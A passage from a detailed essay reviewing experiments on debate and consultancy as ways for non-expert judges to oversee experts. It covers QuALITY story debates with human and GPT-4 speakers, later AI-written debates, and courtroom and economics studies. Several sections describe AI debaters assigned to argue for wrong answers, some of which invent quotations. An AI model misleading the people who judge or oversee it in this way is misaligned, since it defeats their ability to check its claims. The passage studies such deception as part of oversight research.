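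Poor writing doesn't seem to be the explanation. Members of the research team read a sample of the stories and scored the arguments out of ten, and every type of argument averaged above 7. About 90% of the honest side's rebuttals and 85% of the dishonest side's answered the argument they attacked. But the raters noticed that on some questions one answer was plainly false, which put the writer defending it at a serious disadvantage. Other questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers were defensible even though one was better. Parrish and colleagues suspect that these interpretive questions make this a hard setting for debate.

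They conclude that debate may harm accuracy on such questions when judges have little reason to abstain. A non-significant difference among 16 judges is too weak to support that conclusion. Their experiment is better evidence for the narrower claim that one round of rebuttal adds little when the judge already has both sides' quotations and five minutes with the text. It is weaker evidence about a judge who can't see the text at all.

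### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues hid the text from the judge, who could see only what the debaters quoted. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, about half an hour's reading. The questions came from the hard half of QuALITY, and the researchers dropped any that earlier readers thought could be answered from a sentence or two of context, since one good quotation might have ended the debate.

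The judge first read the question and the two answers and wrote down a probability for each. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. Each speech could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story, so a round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. The software highlighted every genuine quotation in yellow, so a debater could choose a misleading line but couldn't invent one.

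After each round the judge updated her probabilities, which the debaters could see. She could ask questions, demand that someone extend a quotation, or say what was bothering her. Then she decided whether to stop. In every round after the first, debater B could read debater A's speech before replying, which gave B the last-speaker advantage that Kovařík and Carey describe.

Consultancy worked the same way, but with one speaker, who had twice as much space as each debater. The judge knew which answer the speaker was defending but not whether it was right.

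The researchers settled on this format after pilots in which judges couldn't speak. In those debates, judges had basic misunderstandings that nobody cleared up, debaters couldn't tell whether they had already won a point, and honest debaters often agreed to stop too early because they overestimated how convincing they had been.

The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. They had far more practice at arguing than most people who write for freelancing websites. The researchers paid them by the hour and ranked them on separate leaderboards for judging, honest debating and dishonest debating. Nobody judged two questions about the same story.

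Judges started with almost no opinion. In 91% of debates, the judge's first probability was between 45% and 55%. They might still have scored above 50% unaided, since a judge who writes down 50% may lean the right way if forced to choose. Khan and colleagues found that judges given only the question and answers did better than chance on similar questions. But the judges in this experiment can't have brought much knowledge of their own to the debates.

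### 84% against 74%

Judges' accuracy was 84% across 154 debates and 74% across 96 consultancies. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimated ceiling is 92.5%. Debate therefore achieved (84 − 50) / (92.5 − 50), or 80%, of the possible gain over guessing, and consultancy achieved (74 − 50) / (92.5 − 50), or 56%.

Debates were also quicker. They averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and were 68% as long. Judges had seen an average of 3.5% of the story by the end of a debate and 5.8% by the end of a consultancy, but they were more likely to be wrong after a consultancy.

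Michael and colleagues report p = 0.04 for the difference in accuracy. This means that if debate and consultancy were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. Some arithmetic on their published figures shows how narrowly the result passed the usual 5% threshold. The percentages fit 130 right answers in 154 debates and 71 in 96 consultancies. The standard error of the difference is then

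√(0.844 × 0.156 / 154 + 0.740 × 0.260 / 96) = 0.053

and 1.96 times that is 10.5 points. The advantage itself is also about 10.5 points before rounding, so the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 21. If a single one of those 130 judges had chosen the other answer, p would have been 0.06.

So the experiment is compatible with an opponent who adds anywhere from almost nothing to 20 points. By the same arithmetic, debate's 80% share of the possible gain could be anywhere from 68% to 94%, and consultancy's 56% share anywhere from 36% to 77%, even if the ceiling is exactly right. The evidence that both procedures beat guessing is much stronger, because both scored well above 50%.

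Most of the wrong verdicts in consultancy came from sessions with dishonest consultants, who deceived their judges 40% of the time. If consultants had been honest in exactly half the sessions, the overall accuracy of 74% would imply that judges were right about 88% of the time with an honest consultant and 60% with a dishonest one.

habryka (2023), in *Debate helps supervise human experts [Paper]*, an AI Alignment Forum post linking to the study, found 40% puzzlingly low, arguing that a dishonest consultant could refuse to say anything and a judge with no information would be wrong half the time. The lead researcher replied that the judge can see which answer the consultant is supposed to defend, so if he says nothing in its favour, she picks the other one. She makes the same inference as the buyer who notices that the inspection certificate is missing, so the dishonest consultant has to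 make a real case.

Judges also got better at questioning consultants. In feedback sessions the group traded advice, such as asking for the first and last lines of the story, or giving the consultant the judge's best case for the other answer and making him disprove it. Dishonest consultants picked up tips too, such as looking helpful when a suspicious judge asked for evidence for the other answer, since flatly denying that any existed could make her more suspicious. The consultancy figure therefore comes from judges who worked hard at questioning consultants, and more trusting judges would probably have done worse.

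### Weaker debaters

The researchers repeated both procedures with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in place of the human speakers. People still judged.

| | Sessions | Judges right | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

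With GPT-4, adding an opponent made no detectable difference to how often judges were right, probably because GPT-4 was a poor liar. Judges were right 87% of the time when the AI consultant defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. A clumsy lie gave judges a strong clue, but a consultant they hadn't caught lying could still be a dishonest one who hadn't slipped yet. GPT-4 was also bad at finding evidence. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was text it had already used.

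Michael and colleagues read these figures as a trend. As the speakers become more skilled, accuracy rises in debate (78% to 84%) and falls in consultancy (80% to 74%). If that continued, an opponent would matter more as experts got better at misleading people. The idea is plausible and fits the theory, but each change is about 6 points, with a margin of error of 10 points or more, and the researchers found no significant difference between either AI condition and either human one. GPT-4 also differed from the debate team in more than skill, because its makers had trained it to be helpful and honest, which may be why it lied so badly.

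### A score that penalises false confidence

The last column of the table comes from the formula that decided the judges' leaderboard:

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the judge's final probability for the right answer, and *t* is the number of times she chose to continue. All scores are zero or below, and higher is better. A judge who guesses 50% without continuing scores log₂(0.5), or −1. A judge who continues twice and finishes with 90% on the right answer scores −0.15 − 0.10, or −0.25. If that 90% is on the wrong answer, she scores −3.32 − 0.10, or −3.42.

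Because confident mistakes lower the score so much, judges do best by reporting what they actually believe. A judge who thinks an answer has a 70% chance of being right can expect a score of −0.88 (before the time penalty) if she reports 70%, and −1.10 if she reports 90%.

Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. A judge who stopped immediately at 50% would have scored −1, so by this measure human debate improved on guessing by only 0.11, and a single human expert was worse than no help. Both AI conditions were also worse than no help.

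Judges who were right 74% of the time could still score below a coin toss. A judge with that accuracy who always reported exactly 74% confidence would average −0.83. Three or four continuations would lower her score by another 0.15 to 0.20, to about −1, roughly what a coin toss scores. The real judges did worse partly because they tended to be overconfident in consultancies.

How much this matters depends on what the judge wants. The researchers chose the penalty of 0.05 per round, and a judge with time to spare might not mind an extra round. Someone who only has to pick an answer is still much better off being right 74% of the time than 50%. But someone who relies heavily on her confidence, for example by betting more when she feels sure, could easily lose by listening to a consultant.

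### Where the judges went wrong

The researchers went through every human session in which the judge chose the wrong answer and labelled the causes. The percentages they published fit 24 debates and 25 consultancies, and one session could have several labels. These are the more common ones:

| Cause | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest speaker didn't use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
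| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest speaker | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest speaker played on a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest debater didn't answer the opponent | 21% | 0% |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

In just over half of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant, as when one judge never heard about Pashkov's stolen car. Khan and colleagues later found that this was also by far the most common error when AI systems played the consultant. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites the human result as a reason to worry about people who question a single AI system.

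Debates failed differently. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater didn't present useful evidence from the story when it was needed. In a third, the judge stopped either after the opening statements or immediately after changing her mind, so nobody could correct her latest reasoning. Michael and colleagues point out that a simple rule requiring one more round in both cases could prevent this. They had set the penalty for continuing low enough that another round was usually worth it, and they suspect that judges stopped early because judging is tiring.

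From this the researchers argue that debate has more room to improve than consultancy, because better debaters would find the evidence that honest debaters missed, while better consultants would hide evidence more effectively. The claim about consultants is convincing, but the claim about debaters is less so, because dishonest debaters would get better too, as the researchers acknowledge. Missed opportunities are also easy to see in a debate the honest side lost when one knows the right answer and can search the whole story. The 46% is 11 debates out of 24 failures, and the team that designed the experiment did the labelling.

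More generally, the dishonest debaters may not have found their best strategy. If some way of arguing for a wrong answer reliably beats an honest opponent, 19 people over seven months could easily have missed it. The transcripts don't help much, since nobody can tell from them how a judge would have reacted to a strategy no one tried.

### Debates first, consultancies later

The researchers started the conditions at different times. They began collecting debates in February 2023, thought of the consultancy comparison only in June, added the AI debaters in July, and finished in August. Students joined and left during those months, so a somewhat different group judged the consultancies.

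This could have favoured either procedure. By the summer the participants had practised debate for months but were new to consultancy, which should have helped debate. However, the debate figure includes sessions from the early months, when everyone was a beginner, and the consultancy figure does not.

Michael and colleagues checked some of this. The gap between debate and consultancy remained significant (p = 0.0487) when they allowed for differences in skill between judges. They also checked whether unusually easy or hard stories or questions had decided the outcome. There were almost three debates per story on average, so a few unusual stories could have distorted the result, but verdicts on the same story varied about as much as verdicts overall. These checks are somewhat reassuring, but they can't show what would have happened if each session had been randomly assigned to debate or consultancy.

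The questions are also all about short science fiction stories, on which nobody has strong feelings, and the debaters' only advantage is that they have read the story and the judge hasn't. A debater who understands physics has a different kind of advantage over a judge who doesn't, because quoting the right line won't make the judge understand it. In his later talk, Michael calls the result evidence for using debate on hard tasks once AI debaters are strong enough, but adds that it covers only one domain.

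### Quotations or arguments

Michael and colleagues give three reasons why they found a benefit where the earlier experiments hadn't. Their debates could always go on for another round, so a debater who lied had to expect an answer. Their judges could ask questions. The judges also couldn't skim the story, so they had to rely on the debaters. Michael and colleagues changed all three at once and also used trained debaters, so we can't tell which change mattered.

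The experiments also differed in what they compared. The earlier ones compared quotations and arguments with quotations alone, and in the first of them only the quotations helped. The 2023 experiment compared two speakers with one, and had no group that saw only the quotations. A judge gets quotations from both sides in a debate, but from only one side in a consultancy, unless she can extract the others. The opponent's quotations could therefore account for the whole ten-point advantage, with the arguments contributing nothing, in which case the three experiments do not conflict.

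The amount of quotation can't explain debate's advantage, because consultants quoted more than debaters, both per round and in total. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants have to keep producing evidence because judges put so little trust in their word alone. In a debate, they think, a claim gains credibility when the opponent fails to refute it, so the judge can trust statements that come without quotations. The Pashkov judge did reason this way, noting at the end that the opponent hadn't contested any of the evidence. But one transcript, chosen because it was striking, can't show how often judges do this. Showing a group of judges only the quotations from each debate would have tested the explanation directly.

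### The argument over the result

When the study appeared on the forum, one reader was unimpressed. The reader noted that the accuracy figures had wide intervals and that the paper reported only one significant difference in accuracy among four conditions, at p = 0.04, apparently without correcting for multiple comparisons. The reader also suspected that academic incentives would have led the researchers to call almost any result promising. The reader was not enthusiastic about debate but had still expected a larger effect, and was glad that someone had run the study.

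The suspicion about incentives doesn't hold up well, because several of the same researchers had just published two papers reporting in their titles that debate does not help. The statistical complaint is stronger. One of the researchers replied that they hadn't corrected for the other comparisons because human debate against human consultancy was the one they had cared about from the start, and the one where they expected a difference. That defence is reasonable if one accepts their account of what they expected, but it doesn't narrow the interval, and the researcher agreed that more data would have been better. Each debate took about two hours of people's time, and each new question needed a judge who knew nothing about the story.

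The same reply gave reasons to expect a small effect in this setting. Half an hour's reading gives an expert only a small advantage, and an opponent should help more as that advantage grows. A persistent judge can also learn a lot by questioning a consultant, so consultancy was a strong baseline. A second researcher added that most debate errors looked like carelessness, and guessed that more careful judges could reach 90% accuracy or more. The two researchers had judged 36 debates between them without a mistake, but they had also designed the experiment, so they may not be typical of careful judges.

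The experiment makes it more likely than not that a human opponent helps when the judge can't see the text, but it leaves the size of the benefit almost entirely uncertain. With accuracy around these levels, reducing the margin of error on a ten-point difference to 5 points would take roughly 500 debates and 500 consultancies of the same kind. The debates alone would require something like a thousand hours of work.

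Much of the later work has used AI systems as the speakers, with either people or AI systems as judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which includes human judges, keeps the comparison with consultancy. *NYU code debates update postmortem* describes an attempt to move from stories to code. People who had never programmed judged which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, after hearing from AI systems assigned to argue for the right or the wrong one. The team dropped the project in that form after two pilots.

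## Evidence from courts, committees and discussion groups

The story experiments were small because every debate took hours. For decades, legal scholars and political scientists have used quicker methods of studying rival experts to test whether adversarial trials deserve their reputation. Real trials can't settle this because nobody knows for certain which verdicts were correct. Experiments with invented cases or school mathematics avoid that problem, but most of them compare two opposed experts with no expert or with neutral investigators, so they don't show how debate compares with hearing one interested expert.

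### A friendly expert and a hostile one

In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) replaced the court case with two-option math questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. The 324 students had 60 seconds for each problem. They gained 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for a blank one.

Some students worked alone. For the rest, the experimenters picked two students at random before each problem, showed them the correct answer, and let each of them report "a" or "b" to the others, truthfully or not. One of the two, the friendly expert, gained 50 cents for every student who then answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every student who answered wrongly. The hostile expert's pay was the reverse. Usually eleven students answered, so each expert could gain or lose up to $5.50. The students answering knew that one expert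 was friendly and the other hostile, but not which was which.

Economists call statements like these cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by making them and the listener can't check them. Theory predicts that judges will ignore them. When the two experts disagreed, the reports were no help. Students who heard one "a" and one "b" earned an estimated 1.5 cents less per problem than students working alone, a difference well within the margin of error.

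Sometimes, though, the hostile expert told the truth, and he would lose nothing by doing so if he expected everyone to ignore him. The judges seem to have assumed that two experts who agreed must be right. This worked well, because both experts lied about the same problem only twice in the experiment. Hearing two true answers raised the chance of a correct choice by 37 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 24 to 51.

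Across all problems, experts who gave only an answer raised earnings by 5.6 cents per problem, with an interval that just includes zero. Boudreau and McCubbins concluded in 2008 that competition alone helps judges, but a year later they described the same result as showing that competition tends not to help. The benefit here came from experts agreeing with each other, which judges of a debate never see.

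### When the experts give reasons

In other sessions the experts held a short debate. The friendly expert always defended the correct answer and the hostile one always defended the wrong one. Each could speak up to three times and had to give a reason each time, which they either wrote or picked from a list of correct and incorrect reasons. They could answer each other's reasons but couldn't switch answers. The remaining students then read the transcript and had 60 seconds to decide.

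Accuracy was 44 points higher than among students working alone, with an interval from 33 to 56. This looks far larger than anything in the story experiments, but part of it may come from the scoring, because Boudreau and McCubbins counted a blank as a wrong answer. Boudreau's 2007 dissertation, *When Do Simple Cues Make Citizens Smart?*, used the same kind of problem and noted that students often left problems blank for fear of losing money. If such a student reads a debate, learns nothing and tosses a coin, her accuracy under this scoring rises from 0% to 50%, although on average she earns no more.

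Earnings are a fairer measure, and they are easy to convert into accuracy. If *C* is the share of problems a student gets right and *W* the share she gets wrong, she earns ½(*C* − *W*) dollars per problem. Counting each blank as half a right answer, as if she had tossed a coin, her accuracy is

*C* + ½(1 − *C* − *W*) = ½ + ½(*C* − *W*)

Each cent she earns per problem therefore corresponds to one percentage point of accuracy above 50%. On this scale, reading a debate raised accuracy by 13 points (interval about 5 to 21). When the experts had to pay $1 for every statement, the gain was 15 points (interval about 8 to 23).

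These gains are measured against the judges' unaided accuracy, and the judges could see the whole problem and try to solve it themselves. No one in the experiment read a lone expert's reasons, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from having an opponent.

Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, then separated the results by difficulty. They called a problem hard if fewer than half of the students working alone had solved it. The table gives their estimates of earnings per problem, with the equivalent accuracy in brackets.

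| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| No experts | 29 cents (79%) | 2 cents (52%) |
| Two opposed experts, answers only | 25 cents (75%) | 13 cents (63%) |
| Two opposed experts, free exchange of reasons | 45 cents (95%) | 12 cents (62%) |

Debate made judges nearly perfect on easy problems, but on hard problems they were right 62% of the time, about as often as when the experts gave only their answers. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that most of the student judges couldn't follow the reasons on hard problems, or that the experts ended up accusing each other of lying.

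Judges could use good advice even on hard problems. When the experimenters fined experts $15 for a lie, which made lying unprofitable for both experts, judges earned 40 cents on these problems, equivalent to 90% accuracy. They could do well once they knew the experts had no reason to lie, but they couldn't tell from the reasons alone which expert to believe.

The comparison on hard problems is a little unfair to debate, because judges who heard only answers sometimes heard two matching true ones, and judges who read debates never did. Debate did as well without that advantage, so the reasons given in debates may have helped somewhat. Even so, the result supports the earlier worry that an opponent can help only if the judge recognises a flaw when someone points it out.

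Both skilled and less skilled judges probably gained from the debates. Boudreau and McCubbins also claim that the exchange of reasons closes the gap between the two groups, but there is no good evidence that the less skilled judges caught up. The less skilled judges were the half of the students with the lower SAT mathematics scores, though they were still fairly good, scoring from 450 to 660 out of 800. Working alone, they earned 9 cents per problem and the more skilled half earned 16. After reading debates, the two groups earned 27 and 34 cents. The estimated gap is 7 cents in both cases, but it was statistically significant only among students working alone. Among those who read debates, the interval runs from −6 to 22 cents. When the experts had to pay for their statements, the estimated gap grew to 11 cents.

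### One hostile expert, with and without an opponent

Boudreau's dissertation adds the missing single-expert condition. In its experiments, 369 students solved the same kind of problem, most of them after hearing from one expert whose interests they knew. The expert could give only an answer, without reasons.

Students without an expert earned 13 cents per problem. With a friendly expert they earned 42 cents, equivalent to 92% accuracy. The gain of 29 cents is about twice what students gained in the later experiments from reading two opposed experts' reasons.

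The lone hostile expert faced different fines and checks in different conditions. In the strictest condition, the experimenters checked every answer, replaced any lie with the truth, and charged the expert $2 for lying. In other conditions, they checked answers only some of the time. Boudreau and McCubbins later used several of the same rules with a friendly and a hostile expert together, so we can compare how much each arrangement helped. The figures are gains, in cents per problem, over students without experts.

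| Rule for the experts | One hostile expert | One friendly and one hostile expert |
|---|---|---|
| $15 fine for lying | +26 | +29 |
| $5 fine for lying | −3 | +25 |
| $1 fine for lying | +4 | +23 |
| Every answer checked, $2 fine | +26 | +34 |
| Half the answers checked, $2 fine | +10 | +13 |

The second expert made a large difference with the smaller fines but added little with a $15 fine, because even the lone hostile expert then had every reason to tell the truth.

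The payoffs suggest why, at least for the $5 fine. A hostile expert who lies unopposed and convinces all eleven judges gains $5.50, or 50 cents after the fine. If a friendly expert contradicts him, the judges may ignore both experts and solve the problem themselves, earning about 13 cents each. The hostile expert loses whatever the judges gain, so he loses about $1.43 plus the $5 fine, or $6.43 in total. He would lose only $5.50 if he told the truth and everyone believed him, so the friendly expert's disagreement is enough to make lying slightly worse for him than telling the truth.

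This doesn't explain why the $1 fine worked about as well as the larger ones in the two-expert experiments. With that fine, a contradicted liar would lose $2.43, which is still less than he would lose by telling the truth. Boudreau and McCubbins also found the result surprising. Perhaps the students disliked paying a penalty for lying, however small.

The two columns come from different experiments, and students weren't randomly assigned to hear one expert or two. The figures for one expert are plain differences between averages, while those for two experts adjust for problem difficulty and student skill. Only 39 students heard a lone expert who faced a $5 fine. The second expert's pay also gave him a reason to help the judges, not just to oppose the first expert. Unlike a consultant, the lone expert here always wanted the judge to be wrong.

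The same experiments also show that human judges may not reach 100% even with a perfect answer key. Boudreau and McCubbins cite an earlier study in which the experimenters checked every statement by a single expert, so that students always heard the right answer, yet the students answered only 83% of the problems correctly. In another experiment, by Lupia and McCubbins, people earned money for predicting that a hidden coin had landed heads, whether or not it had, and only 86% of their predictions were heads. Students who had behaved oddly in the checked sessions said afterwards that they had been bored, had made a mistake, or had wanted to see what would happen.

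### What lawyers look for and what they pass on

Boudreau and McCubbins gave their experts the answer, but lawyers have to look for evidence. Defenders of adversarial trials claim that partisans search harder than neutral investigators. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) tested this claim in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* with 104 first-year law students, who played attorneys in an invented criminal case.

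In the case, a man called Zemp knocks his friend Adams to the floor of a tavern and throws something at him. Adams stabs Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. The question is whether Adams used more force than self-defence allows. The students used points to buy facts about the case in five rounds, and each new fact cost more than the last. Unspent points supposedly counted towards their pay.

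Half the students were partisans, whose pay depended partly on a verdict for their client. The other half were neutral attorneys, instructed to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers also controlled what the students found, so that 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts favoured a given side.

Partisan attorneys bought significantly more facts than neutral attorneys only when the facts were against them. Neutral attorneys bought about 22 facts on average. Partisans who expected to face another partisan bought 27.5 when a quarter of the facts helped them, 19.6 when the facts were balanced, and 17.0 when three quarters helped them.

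The neutral attorneys' results suggest that people can search diligently for evidence on both sides when someone simply asks them to be fair. But these results aren't a direct test of Dewatripont and Tirole's model, in which a lone investigator earns a reward for evidence that changes the decision, because the attorneys had no such reward.

The students then chose which facts to send to the judge. Neutral attorneys passed on roughly the mixture they had found, while partisans left out almost everything that hurt their client. Lind and colleagues combined the students into pairs to see what a judge would have received. Two partisans who started with balanced facts gave the judge a balanced set. When the facts were split 25% to 75% against one side, two partisans presented about 36% to 64%, which made the weaker side look stronger than it was.

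The difference in effort explains this shift almost exactly. The partisan with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts, and a quarter of them, about 6.9, helped that case. The opponent bought 17.0, and three quarters of them, about 12.8, helped the stronger case. If each passes on only the helpful facts, the weaker side supplies 6.9 of the 19.7 facts passed on, or 35%.

Lind and colleagues think this may protect against misleading early evidence. If the facts an attorney happens to find first are unusually bad for his client, he keeps looking, and the judge ends up with a more balanced picture. They admit that when the early facts are representative, the same searching makes the stronger side's case look weaker than it should.

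The experiment collected no verdicts, so it can't show which procedure is more accurate. If a judge simply counted facts and sided with the majority, moving the split from 25–75 to 36–64 would make her less confident but wouldn't change her decision. Partisans also didn't give the judge more information, since every combination of attorneys gave her between 18 and 20 different facts on average.

The pairing of one partisan and one neutral attorney is closer to the case of a single interested expert. When the available facts were balanced, those the pair presented split about 60–40 in the partisan's favour, enough to decide the case if the judge counts facts. With a partisan on each side, the split returned to 50–50, but two neutral attorneys also avoided the bias.

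### Jurors who become more suspicious of everyone

American courts rely on cross-examination and opposing experts to protect jurors from bad science. According to *Expert Evidence*, a research summary on the psychologist Margaret Kovera's website, neither safeguard seems to work as intended. When lawyers hire opposing experts to testify against poor research, the experts do point out its flaws, but jurors who hear them appear to become more suspicious of expert evidence in general without getting better at telling sound research from flawed. Cross-examination doesn't seem to make jurors more sensitive to flaws either.

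This result is discouraging for debate. In the earlier worked example, an opponent whose attacks succeeded equally often against true and false quotations did more harm than good.

Scientific testimony is a hard test of debate because a juror may not know why a missing control group matters even after an expert has mentioned it. The judges in the story debates had an easier task when a debater showed that a quotation left out the next sentence. The hard mathematics problems are more like scientific testimony, and there too the experts' arguments seem to have done little to help people decide whom to believe.

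### Critics who don't defend another answer

Committees sometimes ask one member to play devil's advocate, attacking a proposal without supporting an alternative. This gives the committee some of the benefit of an opponent, and the earlier worked example can show how much.

There, a judge who believed a lone expert only when he could show a convincing quotation was right 70% of the time. Now add a critic who knows the text and attacks whatever the expert shows. With the success rates used earlier, a convincing quotation for the true answer exists and survives the attack 72% of the time, and one for the false answer does so 10% of the time. The judge accepts the expert's answer if his quotation survives and picks the other answer if it doesn't. Her accuracy is

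½ × 0.72 + ½ × 0.90 = 81%

Two full debaters also brought her to 81%, so in this model the whole gain comes from the critic's attack, and he doesn't need to present a case of his own. Real opponents may add more. In the Pashkov debate, the honest debater won by bringing up the stolen car, not by attacking his opponent's quotation.

The critic's value also depends on how often the expert is right. A committee usually hears a recommendation that the expert chose because he thought it was correct, rather than one assigned to him by a coin flip. Suppose he is right 90% of the time and everything else stays the same. He will then be right with no surviving quotation 0.9 × 0.28 = 25% of the time, and wrong with no surviving quotation 0.1 × 0.90 = 9% of the time. So even when no quotation survives, his recommendation is still more likely to be right than wrong, and the committee should follow it.

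A committee that instead rejected every recommendation whose evidence didn't survive criticism would be right only 74% of the time, compared with 90% without a critic. With these numbers, the critic improves the decision only if the expert is right less than about 76% of the time. In the experiments with assigned answers, the adviser is right half the time, which makes a critic particularly useful. A large gain over consultancy in those experiments may therefore shrink or disappear when the lone adviser is usually right.

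### Working out the answer together

Members of a discussion can abandon a bad answer as soon as they recognise it. Boudreau and McCubbins describe a related experiment by McCubbins and Rodriguez, in which students could exchange reasons with peers before answering. Accuracy rose significantly when this was free, but when it cost money, accuracy fell below that of students who couldn't communicate.

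In the same research, people seem to have stopped listening as the charge for information rose. When it was free, 97% of students chose to receive information from others. The share fell to 50% with a small charge and 4% with a larger one.

By contrast, charging the opposed experts $1 per statement made no detectable difference to how much their debates helped. They had up to $5.50 at stake, so they could still gain by arguing. Members of a discussion who have nothing to gain from persuading anyone may not bother to speak, which suggests that assigning sides can be useful when speaking takes effort. However, the two experiments differ in other ways, and the judges in the debates didn't have to pay to read the transcripts.

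Discussion can also produce large gains for reasons that don't carry over to debate. Suppose a group is asked whether a shirt is cheaper than it was at the start, or the same price, after a shop raises its price by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%. One example is enough to correct someone who thinks the two changes cancel out. A $100 shirt goes up to $120, and 20% of $120 is $24, so it ends at $96. Once one member gives this example, the others can check it themselves.

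If 30% of people would solve this puzzle alone, and everyone accepts the solution once they hear it, a group of five fails only when none of its members solves it. The group succeeds

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

of the time. This is a gain of 53 points even though nobody has become better at reasoning. The group only needed one person to find the answer and the others to recognise it.

We can infer very little about debate from that figure, because both debaters know the answer from the start and one of them must try to stop the judge from recognising it. On the shirt puzzle he would probably fail, because the judge can do the sum herself. A lone dishonest consultant might well succeed by saying that the two changes cancel out. If he fools everyone who wouldn't have solved the puzzle alone, and an honest consultant convinces everyone, accuracy in consultancy is (100% + 30%) / 2, or 65%, and debate would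 raise it to 100%.

Most of the questions that people want debates to settle, such as what showed Si Pond's humility, have no answer that a short calculation can prove. Readers discussing such a question could at least say which answer they found more convincing and why, but in a debate the reader with the wrong answer has to keep defending it even if he privately agrees with his opponent.

A group can also improve a numerical estimate by averaging its members' guesses. If four people guess the weight of an ox, and their errors are independent with a typical size of 20 kilograms, the average of their guesses has a typical error of only 10 kilograms. High and low guesses partly cancel, so nobody has to prove which guess is right. Talking first may help them share useful facts, but it can also make their errors more alike, which makes averaging less effective.

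Guesses in a discussion group are informative because they reflect what each person believes. When four out of five people who have read a story prefer the same answer, their agreement is evidence for it, even before they explain their reasons. Debaters' positions don't provide this evidence, because the experimenter assigned them.

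## People judging debates written by AI systems

An AI system can write both sides of a debate in minutes, while people need hours. Later experiments with human judges have therefore used debates written by AI systems, which makes larger samples practical.

These experiments still measure what a person can learn from two opposed arguments. The same AI system plays both debaters, so neither side has the better speaker, which nobody can guarantee when people debate. The experiments are weaker evidence about human debaters. An AI system has read far more than any person and boredom never affects its arguments, but it can argue weakly for a wrong answer, as GPT-4 did in the 2023 experiment. Khan and colleagues found that their AI debaters often conceded when assigned a wrong answer, and reworded the instructions to reduce this.

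### The story questions again

Like the 2023 experiment, Khan and colleagues' study used hidden QuALITY stories and quotations checked by software. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023. Each debate lasted three rounds, and neither debater saw the other's speech until the round was over. To make the speeches more convincing, the researchers had the model write 16 drafts of each, and another copy that hadn't read the story picked the one it rated most persuasive. They used the same method for the consultants' speeches.

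The researchers trained 30 paid judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their verdicts best, without considering whose verdicts were correct. The main test followed several weeks of trial runs and produced 953 verdicts on 47 questions, each about a different story.

Judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. The error counts imply that about half the verdicts came after debates and half after consultancies. If all the verdicts were independent, debate's true advantage would be between about 5 and 15 points. The real interval is wider because the verdicts came from only 47 questions and 21 judges. This result is still much firmer evidence than the experiment with human debaters, where the interval ran from about 0 to 21 points.

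The 60% figure for unaided judges is less reliable. It comes from a later run in which judges gave 480 verdicts on just 24 other questions. A few unusually easy or hard questions could have moved it by several points, so the 28-point gain over unaided judgement is approximate.

In some sessions judges read a finished transcript, and in others they could question the speakers after each round. Being able to ask questions made no difference to judges' accuracy in debates, which surprised the researchers, because questions let a judge steer a debate towards whatever she is unsure about. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both formats (p = 0.001 when they only read, p = 0.048 when they could ask questions). In the trial runs, the researchers varied the instructions, the length of the speeches and the version of GPT-4. Across all these experiments, judges who read debates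 were right 86% to 92% of the time, and they were more accurate with debate than with consultancy whenever the researchers tried both.

Khan and colleagues also looked into whether quotations or arguments help judges more. Of 16 judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. An AI judge did much better when it was given only the quotations than when it was also given the arguments. This matches what Parrish and colleagues found with people who could see the story, but it doesn't show how human judges would do with quotations alone when the story is hidden.

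### More persuasive debaters

If both debaters become more persuasive, a judge could end up more often right or more often wrong. Khan and colleagues tested this with a tournament between 20 AI debaters, using an AI judge. They rated the debaters on the Elo scale, which chess players use. On this scale, a debater rated *E*₁ beats one rated *E*₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

A debater rated 200 points above its opponent wins about 76% of the time. Higher-rated debaters gained more from defending the right answer, so the judge reached the right verdict more often when two copies of a highly rated debater argued against each other. In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

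The check with human judges was much smaller. The main test had used a debater rated 141. The researchers gave people debates by two weaker debaters, rated 79 and −60, and collected 519 verdicts on 32 new questions. Some of those verdicts were on consultancies rather than debates. Judges were less accurate with each of these debaters than in any of the debates written by GPT-4 models, which supports the idea that better debaters help people too.

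However, judges did about equally well with both weak debaters, although the ratings predict that the higher-rated one should win 69% of debates between them. Ratings based on an AI judge's verdicts are evidently a poor guide to what persuades people. The stronger debater may also have helped because it found better evidence. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong in the main test, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, and weaker debaters were more likely to invent quotations. So the check with people is good evidence that competent debaters help, but it doesn't isolate the effect of persuasiveness.

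### Claims about COVID-19

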